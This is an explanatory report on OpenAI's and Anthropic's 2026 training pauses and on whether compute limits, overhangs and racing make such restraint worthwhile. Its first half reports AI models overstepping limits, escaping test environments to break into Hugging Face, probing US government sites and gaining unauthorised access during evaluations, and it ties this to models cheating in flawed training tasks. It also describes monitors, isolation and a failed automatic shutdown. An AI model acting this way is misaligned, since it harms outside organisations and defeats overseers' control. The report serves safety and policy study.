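OpenAI had already restricted one model before the summer's best-known incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The next day OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test. They were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards because the company had relied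 on the test environment to contain them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one and restarted those that met new security rules.

A second reason to slow down was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI paused all work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, as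 its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to be moved to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI did not mention any pause in pretraining.

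Meanwhile, its engineers separated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and removed access rights that nobody needed all the time. They also extended the company's monitoring, which had not covered all the training and inference in which models used tools. Simple detectors now check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

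OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% overhead, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. With that overhead, a fixed number of machines could do about 17% less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). RL is particularly affected because a model attempts its tasks many times, and every attempt is inference.

Monitoring continues to use compute after a pause ends, and may set research back more than the pause itself. If the monitored inference takes up a quarter of a company's research compute, monitoring would use another 5% of that compute for as long as it ran, whereas stopping all research for two weeks would lose 3.8% of a year's work (2/52).

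In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Altman gave no amounts.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. By then it had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). One safeguard had also weakened. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety documentation records a decline in how easily monitors can spot misalignment in Astra's reasoning.

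### The September breach

On 20 September, a research model OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff halted the run by hand about two and a half hours later (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

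Five days after the breach, OpenAI announced that it had halted training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The halt was broader than the one in August but affected only internal work. ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running normally, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

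OpenAI considered the September breach less serious than its earlier incidents, but decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training. According to 北京商报, the reward system in the original run already penalised this kind of escape. That makes the decision easier to understand, because closing the gap in the network would not have removed whatever tendency led the model to look for one.

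OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to a Reuters report of 23 October carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the second pause began on the day of the announcement, it lasted about six days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and says it will do so until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

That rule is much stricter than the August measures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had cut the number of connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then used a large amount of compute to have AI agents search for weaknesses, and 凤凰网 reports that they found flaws in almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws and told the suppliers about them.

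It is unclear what became of the large RL run that OpenAI put on hold in August. Reuters reported only that RL on frontier models had resumed. OpenAI may have started that run in October with the rest of its RL training, changed it, or kept it on hold.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Among more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A few days later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests.

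Anthropic announced its pause on 31 August, when it was mostly over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause. For several weeks, the company stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, to train unreleased models. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. It did not report pausing pretraining or the rest of its RL.

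By the end of August, most of the RL and all the tests were running again. Some environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until a new detector was improved. The detector blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a staff member. Anthropic had also put its riskiest tests under stronger isolation and asked outside testers to adopt similar precautions.

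Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' behaviour. The models had been slow to accept evidence that they were dealing with real systems and willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed, particularly those that a model could solve by cheating or could not solve honestly.

It tested this idea by training a model on 80 real RL environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public versions of Claude misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since a normal training mix contains far fewer flawed environments. But unlike the comparisons between companies' models, it compares the same model before and after training,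 and it suggests that flawed environments can produce this behaviour without any increase in pretraining compute.

Anthropic had taken larger steps earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its main models' RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, temporarily took some researchers off pretraining and RL, and stopped work on most new product features. The April measures probably disrupted the company more than its summer pause did.

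Yet Anthropic says the spring security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. The incidents it reported in July happened in those evaluations.

### How much the repairs helped

OpenAI's September breach was smaller than the July one. The model reached one chatbot, whereas in July the models had broken into accounts at four outside services. The new monitoring partly worked, alerting the company within minutes, but the network restrictions and the automatic shutdown failed.

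Two incidents with different models and tasks are too few to show a trend, and nobody knows how many breaches OpenAI would have had without the August pause. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that monitors more of its work will find more incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL. Some of that activity might have gone unnoticed if the company had not reviewed its records.

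Serious failures may also be too rare for a company to tell within a few weeks whether its repairs have worked. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same risk, the company would need about 141,000 (3 × 47,000) new runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. In practice the risk is concentrated in badly configured environments, so checking those directly is quicker, though this works only for weaknesses somebody thinks to check.

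The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) covers the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, so it is better evidence of how much needed repairing than of how well the repairs worked.

A company could make most of these repairs while training continued. But during a pause, no powerful model runs in the insecure environment, and engineers can rebuild systems that would otherwise be in use. During its April freeze, for example, Anthropic asked the teams responsible for RL environments to test and fix them.

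It is less clear that the pauses made the models better behaved. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critic of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident worries that the company confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. Isolation and monitoring limit the harm a model can do but do not make it less inclined to escape. OpenAI also extended its alignment training to more stages of RL and rewarded models for being honest about their actions. The September model's behaviour suggests that such training was not yet reliable, though OpenAI has not said how much of it that model had received.

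### Doubts about the pauses

Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own statements about what had stopped and when it restarted. Both companies arranged for METR to examine their incidents, but examining an incident does not confirm that a training run stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step" in an interview with Nolan. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

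The companies also had commercial reasons to appear careful. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most careful about safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Altman's own explanation was that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

A company could also use a safety pause to hide a failed run. Training runs sometimes fail for technical reasons, and saying that one was stopped for safety sounds better than admitting that it produced a disappointing model. An outsider would need access to the run's records to tell the difference. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, and both companies disclosed embarrassing details that they could have left out of a cover story.

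A run can fail and be unsafe for the same reason. Altman told Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". It is dangerous to give powerful tools to a model that cheats on its tasks, and such a model is also a worse product. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February, and it would have had good reason to do so even if it cared only about sales. Some pauses may therefore cost a company less than they seem to, which makes them easier to choose but weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety.

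### Did progress slow down?

The August events delayed Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical capabilities, and nobody outside the company knows the original release date.

Later releases show no obvious gap either. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was already available when Astra came out, and Fable 5.2 had followed by December. Release dates are a poor measure of a pause, though, because a company may have finished most of a model's training before the pause began. The pause would then delay later models instead.

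Pauses this short would hardly show up in capability scores. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year in 2025. If all progress stopped for two weeks, a company would lose about 0.02 units, or 0.04 if it had been improving twice as fast. A pause would also be hard to see in METR's study of Anthropic. Even if Anthropic had stopped completely for a month, its average pace over a year would have fallen by only about 8%, while METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

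The setback was probably smaller still, because neither company stopped everything. Neither reported halting pretraining during the August pauses, so they could keep lowering their pretraining loss while parts of RL were on hold. Their researchers could also write code and plan experiments to run when the machines were available again. OpenAI did write in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

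### Why these were not compute limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each set safeguards as conditions for restarting training, such as better isolation, wider monitoring or a review of the training tasks. None of the conditions concerned how many FLOP a run could use, so a workload that met them could run at full size.

The pauses therefore tested only part of the case for self-imposed limits. They gave the companies time to learn how to control a model but did not make the model weaker. OpenAI released Astra later and with more protection than it otherwise would have, but Astra was still the most capable model the company had released widely. The pauses don't show how well a smaller Astra would have behaved.

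A compute limit might not have prevented the July incident. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as below the critical level. A cap that blocked only models as capable as Astra would still have let Sol run in the same test environment. 北京商报 reports that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was Claude Opus 4.7, from a less capable line than Mythos. To rule out such incidents by limiting capability alone, the companies would have had to stop at a considerably lower level. Better isolation, by contrast, reduces the risk from both weak and strong models.

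A standing limit would have the advantage of applying before anything goes wrong. These pauses mostly came after a model had reached somebody else's systems. The partial exception was OpenAI's decision to hold back work on Astra, which it based on test results before that model had caused any known harm. Pauses also have to be repeated, since a stronger model may find weaknesses that its predecessor missed.

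During its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a detailed argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. If safety research fell behind, the evidence would take longer to gather and training would have to wait, whereas a fixed compute cap would not adjust. But OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and it has not yet committed to a standard that outsiders could hold it to.

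OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run came closest to a compute limit, because OpenAI allowed smaller runs but not the largest. A company that always did this would increase the size of its runs in steps and study each model before training the next, which would also keep the gap between a new model and its monitors small. OpenAI did not say what result from the smaller runs would allow the largest one to begin.

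## Does holding back now cause a faster jump later?

OpenAI and Anthropic ended their 2026 pauses within weeks and still had their chips and researchers when they resumed. After a longer limit, a company might have much more to start with, such as newer chips, better methods or a finished model it had not been using. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Critics of compute limits worry that a company would use it all at once when the limit ended. Dangerous AI would then arrive a little later, but the last steps towards it would be much faster.

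The worry is partly justified, because a company would probably make up some, but not all, of the progress it lost by limiting its compute. Whether this catch-up makes the delay harmful depends on how the limit ends and how capable the models are by then.

### Three kinds of overhang

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014) when considering how suddenly AI might overtake people. If the world already had far more computing power than the first human-level AI needed, people could immediately run a huge number of copies of it. A reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the research group AI Impacts, gives a rough example. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight, so the training chips could have run 1,250 copies.

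In his 2023 essay on planning for AGI, Altman used the risk of a faster jump later as a reason to build AGI soon. He argued that if developers built it while chips were still scarce, they would have few spare chips to speed up suddenly with. That reason has become weaker, partly because OpenAI itself has since spent much more on compute.

People now mostly use the word for what happens after a limit. AI Impacts defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. What builds up depends on the limit:

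| Limit | What builds up | What the company could do when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of a training run | Hardware | Put more of its chips into a single run |
| Compute share cap | Hardware | Move chips from customers and safety work back to capability research |
| Pause in training | Hardware and methods | Train on newer chips with everything its researchers have learned |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Methods | Train a model with the better methods it has been holding back |
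| Deployment lag | Trained models | Use its newest model for research immediately |

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) compare the overhangs left by share caps, loss limits and deployment lags. They note that almost every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang. Pachocki's loss limit would create a slightly smaller one than a limit on all capabilities, because developers could still improve their models after pretraining.

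A company that ends a 14-day lag like Anthropic's can put the finished model it held back to work within a day, but it gains at most 14 days of progress. Chips moved back to capability research take longer to have an effect. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If it had been keeping to the 15% cap they propose, lifting the cap would give its researchers 4.3 times as much compute (64 / 15). They would work 1.9 times as fast if progress is proportional to compute to the power of 0.45, as in the formula given earlier. That would only return the company to its normal pace, unless it had bought more chips in the meantime.

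Unused methods are the hardest to control. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could leak or steal them, which would speed up other developers too.

### How the limit ends

AI Impacts argues that a limit can cause a jump only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up to where it would have been without the limit. If the limit holds permanently, what developers could have done without it doesn't matter.

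Governments seldom lift legal limits all at once. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also from 2023, points out that regulations are easier to pass than to repeal, and that the rules after a ban are often stricter than those before it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines. Some of these have since been loosened, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974. Many supporters of an AI pause similarly want it to last until better rules are ready.

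Voluntary limits have no such protection. A company can quickly lift its own limit, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause by publishing a new policy. Even government rules on AI can end quickly, as the 2023 US executive order did. AI Impacts lists several ways a legal limit could end, including an expiry date, a court ruling and sudden alarm about a foreign rival.

A large overhang also makes a limit harder to keep. As *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) explains, better chips and methods make the forbidden level cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it, and each would gain more by breaking the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a numerical example in which two countries agree to stop when one is six months ahead. If the country behind secretly started again at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's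 level. If it started after two years of growing compute, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader would have less time to respond, so both countries would have to monitor each other more closely. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

### How much ground a company could regain

AI Impacts describes two extremes. After a 12-month pause, progress might resume at its old rate, so that everything afterwards comes 12 months later, or it might catch up to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts puts the actual effect somewhere in between but does not say where.

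In the earlier example, a company's effective compute grew 24-fold a year. If the company stopped training for two years while its hardware and methods kept improving, it could catch up in a single run with 576 times (24²) the effective compute of its last one.

But the company couldn't turn all of that into capability at once. AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer has already done one of 10²⁷ FLOP. The company would also have missed out on benefits like revenue, user data, and research help from the models in between. Some of its best researchers might have left.

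If the whole industry stopped, chipmakers would lose some of their largest customers and probably invest less, which would reduce the hardware overhang. A cap on only the largest training runs would have a much weaker effect, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers. Researchers would also still look for better methods.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the takeoff model described earlier, which allows a rough estimate. Compute quadruples every year, and this doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability. The research a company has completed by month t is then proportional to

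2^(t/12) − 1

The 18-month takeoff period therefore takes 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of research. If the company waits 12 months before starting, it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83, which gives t = 23.2 months. It finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12, so it regains a little over half of the lost time. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 11.2.

This calculation assumes that the pause doesn't affect growth in chip supplies. It leaves out methods discovered during the pause and the difficulty of restarting.

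### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents and reported finding none. It was looking for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and where progress had then caught up.

The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft by then, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars pushed the record up rapidly for two years. The record didn't quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. Few people spend much on record-breaking cars, and someone might have used a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

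Nuclear power is a more important example. The cost of building reactors fell quickly in the early 1960s, then rose as safety rules became stricter. If the early trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper. Even supporters of nuclear power who want looser rules hope for only about a tenfold fall in cost.

These results are evidence against a complete catch-up, but few of the graphs show the relevant case, a temporary ban on a technology whose inputs kept improving. Alcohol under Prohibition is one, but AI Impacts could not find the cost data needed to check for a catch-up. Chips are also easier to redirect than most inputs, since a company can move them from serving customers to training within days.

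The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may be a better precedent. It limited the warships of the main naval powers until the end of 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built about 27 more by the end of 1945. The war is a simpler explanation for this increase than an overhang, because the country would have built many ships even without the treaty. The tonnage figures for the period are also unreliable, and they show no similar jump in most other navies.

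The treaty is still a useful warning. A crisis between rivals could also end a limit on AI, and governments would then be spending heavily on AI just as the restrictions disappeared.

### When the faster climb does more harm than good

Suppose a company stops for 12 months, makes 12 months' worth of progress in the next six, and then continues at its old pace. It has made up half the delay and remains six months behind where it would have been without the pause.

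Suppose also that safety work is most useful during a critical stage just before models become dangerous. At normal speed this stage would last six months. The result depends on when it comes:

| Start of the critical stage | Time before the danger, without the limit | Time before the danger, with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| When the limit begins | 6 critical months | 15 critical months |
| Halfway through the catch-up | 6 ordinary and 6 critical months | 15 ordinary and 3 critical months |
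| After the catch-up | 12 ordinary and 6 critical months | 18 ordinary and 6 critical months |

In the middle row, the company gains nine ordinary months and loses three critical ones. The limit therefore helps if a critical month is worth less than three ordinary months, and does harm if a critical month is worth more. In the other two rows, the limit helps however much a critical month is worth.

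*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives less value to early pauses because it mainly counts time spent in what it calls the "critical window". By that measure, the pause in the middle row halves the useful time, and the pause in the bottom row achieves nothing. Whether this is the right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models. During a long pause, they may run out of useful things to study, which would make the later ordinary months worth less than the early ones.

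In Gan's model, a 12-month pause is assumed to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. As Gan notes, this holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the hardware overhang. If compute keeps growing and the company then resumes at full speed, the same equations give a probability of about 52%. The overhang cancels about a third of the reduction, but the pause still makes the company's AI considerably safer.

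The overhang is worse if each move to a stronger model is more dangerous when developers go faster. If that danger rises as a power of the speed, doubling the speed would have to make each move six to seven times as dangerous before the pause increased the total risk. A smaller effect would be enough if researchers learned much less during the pause than Gan assumes.

### Lifting a limit gradually

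A company can avoid much of the problem by raising its limit in small steps. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that stopping AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a "blunder", but finds choosing the pace of development more promising.

One proposal would let the largest training run grow by 58% a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) instead of fourfold. If methods still improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 9.5-fold a year instead of 24-fold, and in a year the company would make progress that would otherwise take about eight and a half months. It would still build up an overhang, and after three years it could carry out a run 16 times as large as the limit allowed (4³ / 1.58³).

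A possible compromise is to let the limit rise slightly faster than chips improve. By the traditional version of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows by 41% a year. If the limit rose more slowly than that, a developer with a fixed budget would find it easier each year to exceed it. If the limit rose by 58% a year, exceeding it would slowly become harder. This would account for cheaper chips, but not for better methods or the rapid growth in company spending.

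A company also doesn't have to use its spare hardware to go faster. Gan points out that after a year's wait, a company with four times the compute could follow its original full-speed path with an eighth of its machines instead of half. It would reach every level exactly 12 months late and could use the other machines to serve customers or do safety research. But it would have to keep choosing this while its rivals used all their machines.

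### "Dry tinder"

The overhang objection is strongest against long international pauses. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build up compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

Forethought, a research group, is concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Under Plan A, compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast (5²), so one that would have taken a year without the added compute could take about two weeks.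 If the agreement collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625) and could take less than a day.

More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would really do this, since it would lose its own data centres too.

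How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, the pause could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards pausing the growth of hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. The drawback is that better software may be a riskier way to make AI more capable. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient designs may be harder to understand.

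Shorter limits have a much smaller effect. By the same rule, a one-year limit during which compute quadrupled would make an explosion about 2.6 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) therefore treats dry tinder as mainly a problem for international agreements, which could last for years or decades. According to the paper, the United States could slow down alone for at most a year or so.

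### When only one company holds back

If a single company limits its own compute, the effect on chipmakers is small, and hardware continues to improve. Other developers' methods also improve, and the company can copy some of them or learn about them from new staff. It should therefore be able to catch up more easily than an industry that had stopped altogether.

If rivals moved ahead while a developer held back, its later jump in capability may not be sudden for the rest of the world, because people have already had time to study and adapt to models as capable as its next one. The danger is then mostly inside the developer, whose staff have no experience running such a model and whose best monitors are several steps weaker than the model they must check. The developer could reduce this danger by training models of intermediate size first, as OpenAI did when it put its largest RL run on hold.

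If the company is the leader, its jump does move the frontier. But if the leading companies are as close together as Amodei says, it could hardly store up more than a few months of progress before a rival caught up. Anthropic, for example, is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If methods improve sixfold a year, six weeks of progress is equivalent to making the run 23% larger (6^(6/52) = 1.23). If progress is at least twice as fast (36-fold a year), the gain would be over 50%, which is still small compared with the 15-fold increase that Nesov expects between a 10²⁶ run and Anthropic's next one.

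A company also decides when and how its own limit ends. It can plan to lift it gradually, which makes a sudden jump easier to avoid than under a law with a fixed expiry date. But competition could still force it to do so sooner than planned. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model lapses when the company loses its lead, which is when it has the strongest reason to use everything it has stored up.

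A company loses less by holding back if it can catch up later. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related argument about countries, and suggests that slowing down might reduce the United States' overall speed little or not at all because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. AI Impacts likewise observes that whether a leader uses up its lead by pausing depends on how well it can catch up. Being able to catch up easily therefore weakens one common objection to self-imposed limits, that the company will fall behind, but may strengthen another, that its sudden return will be dangerous.

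## Does one company's restraint give the lead to less careful ones?

A company that holds back can start again later, but its rivals keep working in the meantime. If they are less careful, one of them may build the first very dangerous model instead.

Being ahead also has practical advantages. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang describes how American AI companies use their large revenue to attract engineers, who also come for the compute and the colleagues. These attractions can also favour one company over another. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices "with more force". A company that slows down alone risks losing these advantages and, as Fudan University notes in summarising a proposal for a joint pause, may not achieve its wider safety aims either.

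### How much safety a lead can pay for

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this worry as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

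A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The "enmity" between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability, and the enmity between the teams is 0.5. To overtake the leader, the rival has to choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's.

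| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it lets the leader win | Most the rival can get by overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | just under 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | just under 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |

If the leader chooses 0.8, the rival does better by cutting corners. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.4. In general,

leader's safety = lead / enmity

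up to a maximum of 1. In this example the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. With twice the lead, the chance would be 20%.

A developer's lead therefore lets it take some precautions, but a compute limit that only makes the developer less capable shrinks that lead. If the leader gives up 0.1 of capability without becoming safer, its lead halves and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If the enmity in the model's example were 0.2 or lower, the leader could take every precaution and still win, because the rival would prefer a safe AI built by someone else to a dangerous one of its own. This is less bleak than the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compares the companies' position, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

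In the model, all the teams have the same attitude to disaster and cut corners only because of the race. The model therefore can't show how much it matters that a careful company stays ahead of a careless one.

### What compute does to safety spending

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to that question, and they include compute. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety:

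performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

- A and B are constants that set how productive the developer's compute is.
- α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute.
- θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 4 is an 80% chance of avoiding one.

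Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer halves its compute for both purposes. Its performance falls by 29%. If θ is 1.5, its safety odds rise by 19%, because the weaker system is so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, its safety odds fall by 16%. The same condition applies when compute becomes more expensive for everyone. If the developers are identical, the higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably more realistic, but they don't have a measured value for θ.

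A company that limits only its own compute changes the balance between developers, so the results for unequal prices are more relevant. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small discount can make things worse, even when it goes to the somewhat more careful developer, because the others cut back on safety to keep up.

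This suggests that the race argument is strongest for a company that is far ahead of its rivals or far more careful than they are. If a company is only a little more careful, holding back could even help. In some versions of the model, a careless developer with an advantage feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one doesn't cut its safety much to compete. These results come from solving the model numerically for many chosen parameter values, and they change with assumptions such as whether only the winner can cause a disaster.

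### A four-month lead and a six-month delay

How much a company can delay the frontier by pausing depends on how close its nearest rival is. Suppose company A is about to reach a dangerous level of capability, and company B is four months behind. If A pauses for six months, B gets there first, four months later than A would have. The last two months of A's pause don't delay the frontier any further, and during them B is the only company at that level.

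| What happens | Delay at the frontier | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| A stops for three months | 3 months | A, by 1 month |
| A stops for six months | 4 months | B, by 2 months |
| B stops for six months and A carries on | None | A, by 10 months |
| A stops for six months, and B works at half speed until A resumes | 6 months | A, by 1 month |

B might slow down like this if it depends on A's work. A rival can copy published methods, steal unpublished ones, or train its own model on the output of the leader's model (distillation). If B gets half its progress this way, A can stop for much longer before B catches up. But B could also speed up because it sees a chance to win. If it worked a third faster, it would catch up after three months, and A would have delayed the frontier by only that long.

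When a company that is behind limits itself, it doesn't slow progress at the frontier, but it may make the leader safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the second team gives up 0.1 of capability, the leader's advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%.

The table assumes that a company that holds back makes no progress, but Anthropic's six-week delay affects only pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

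### How much worse is the rival?

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), forum user RogerDearnaley explains why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads, and a 60% chance if someone else does. By its own estimate, stopping and losing the lead would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

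That result depends mostly on the gap between the two numbers. If the rival's chance were 75%, losing the lead would mean a drop of only five points. A few extra months of safety research across the industry might make up for five points, but would be much less likely to make up for 20.

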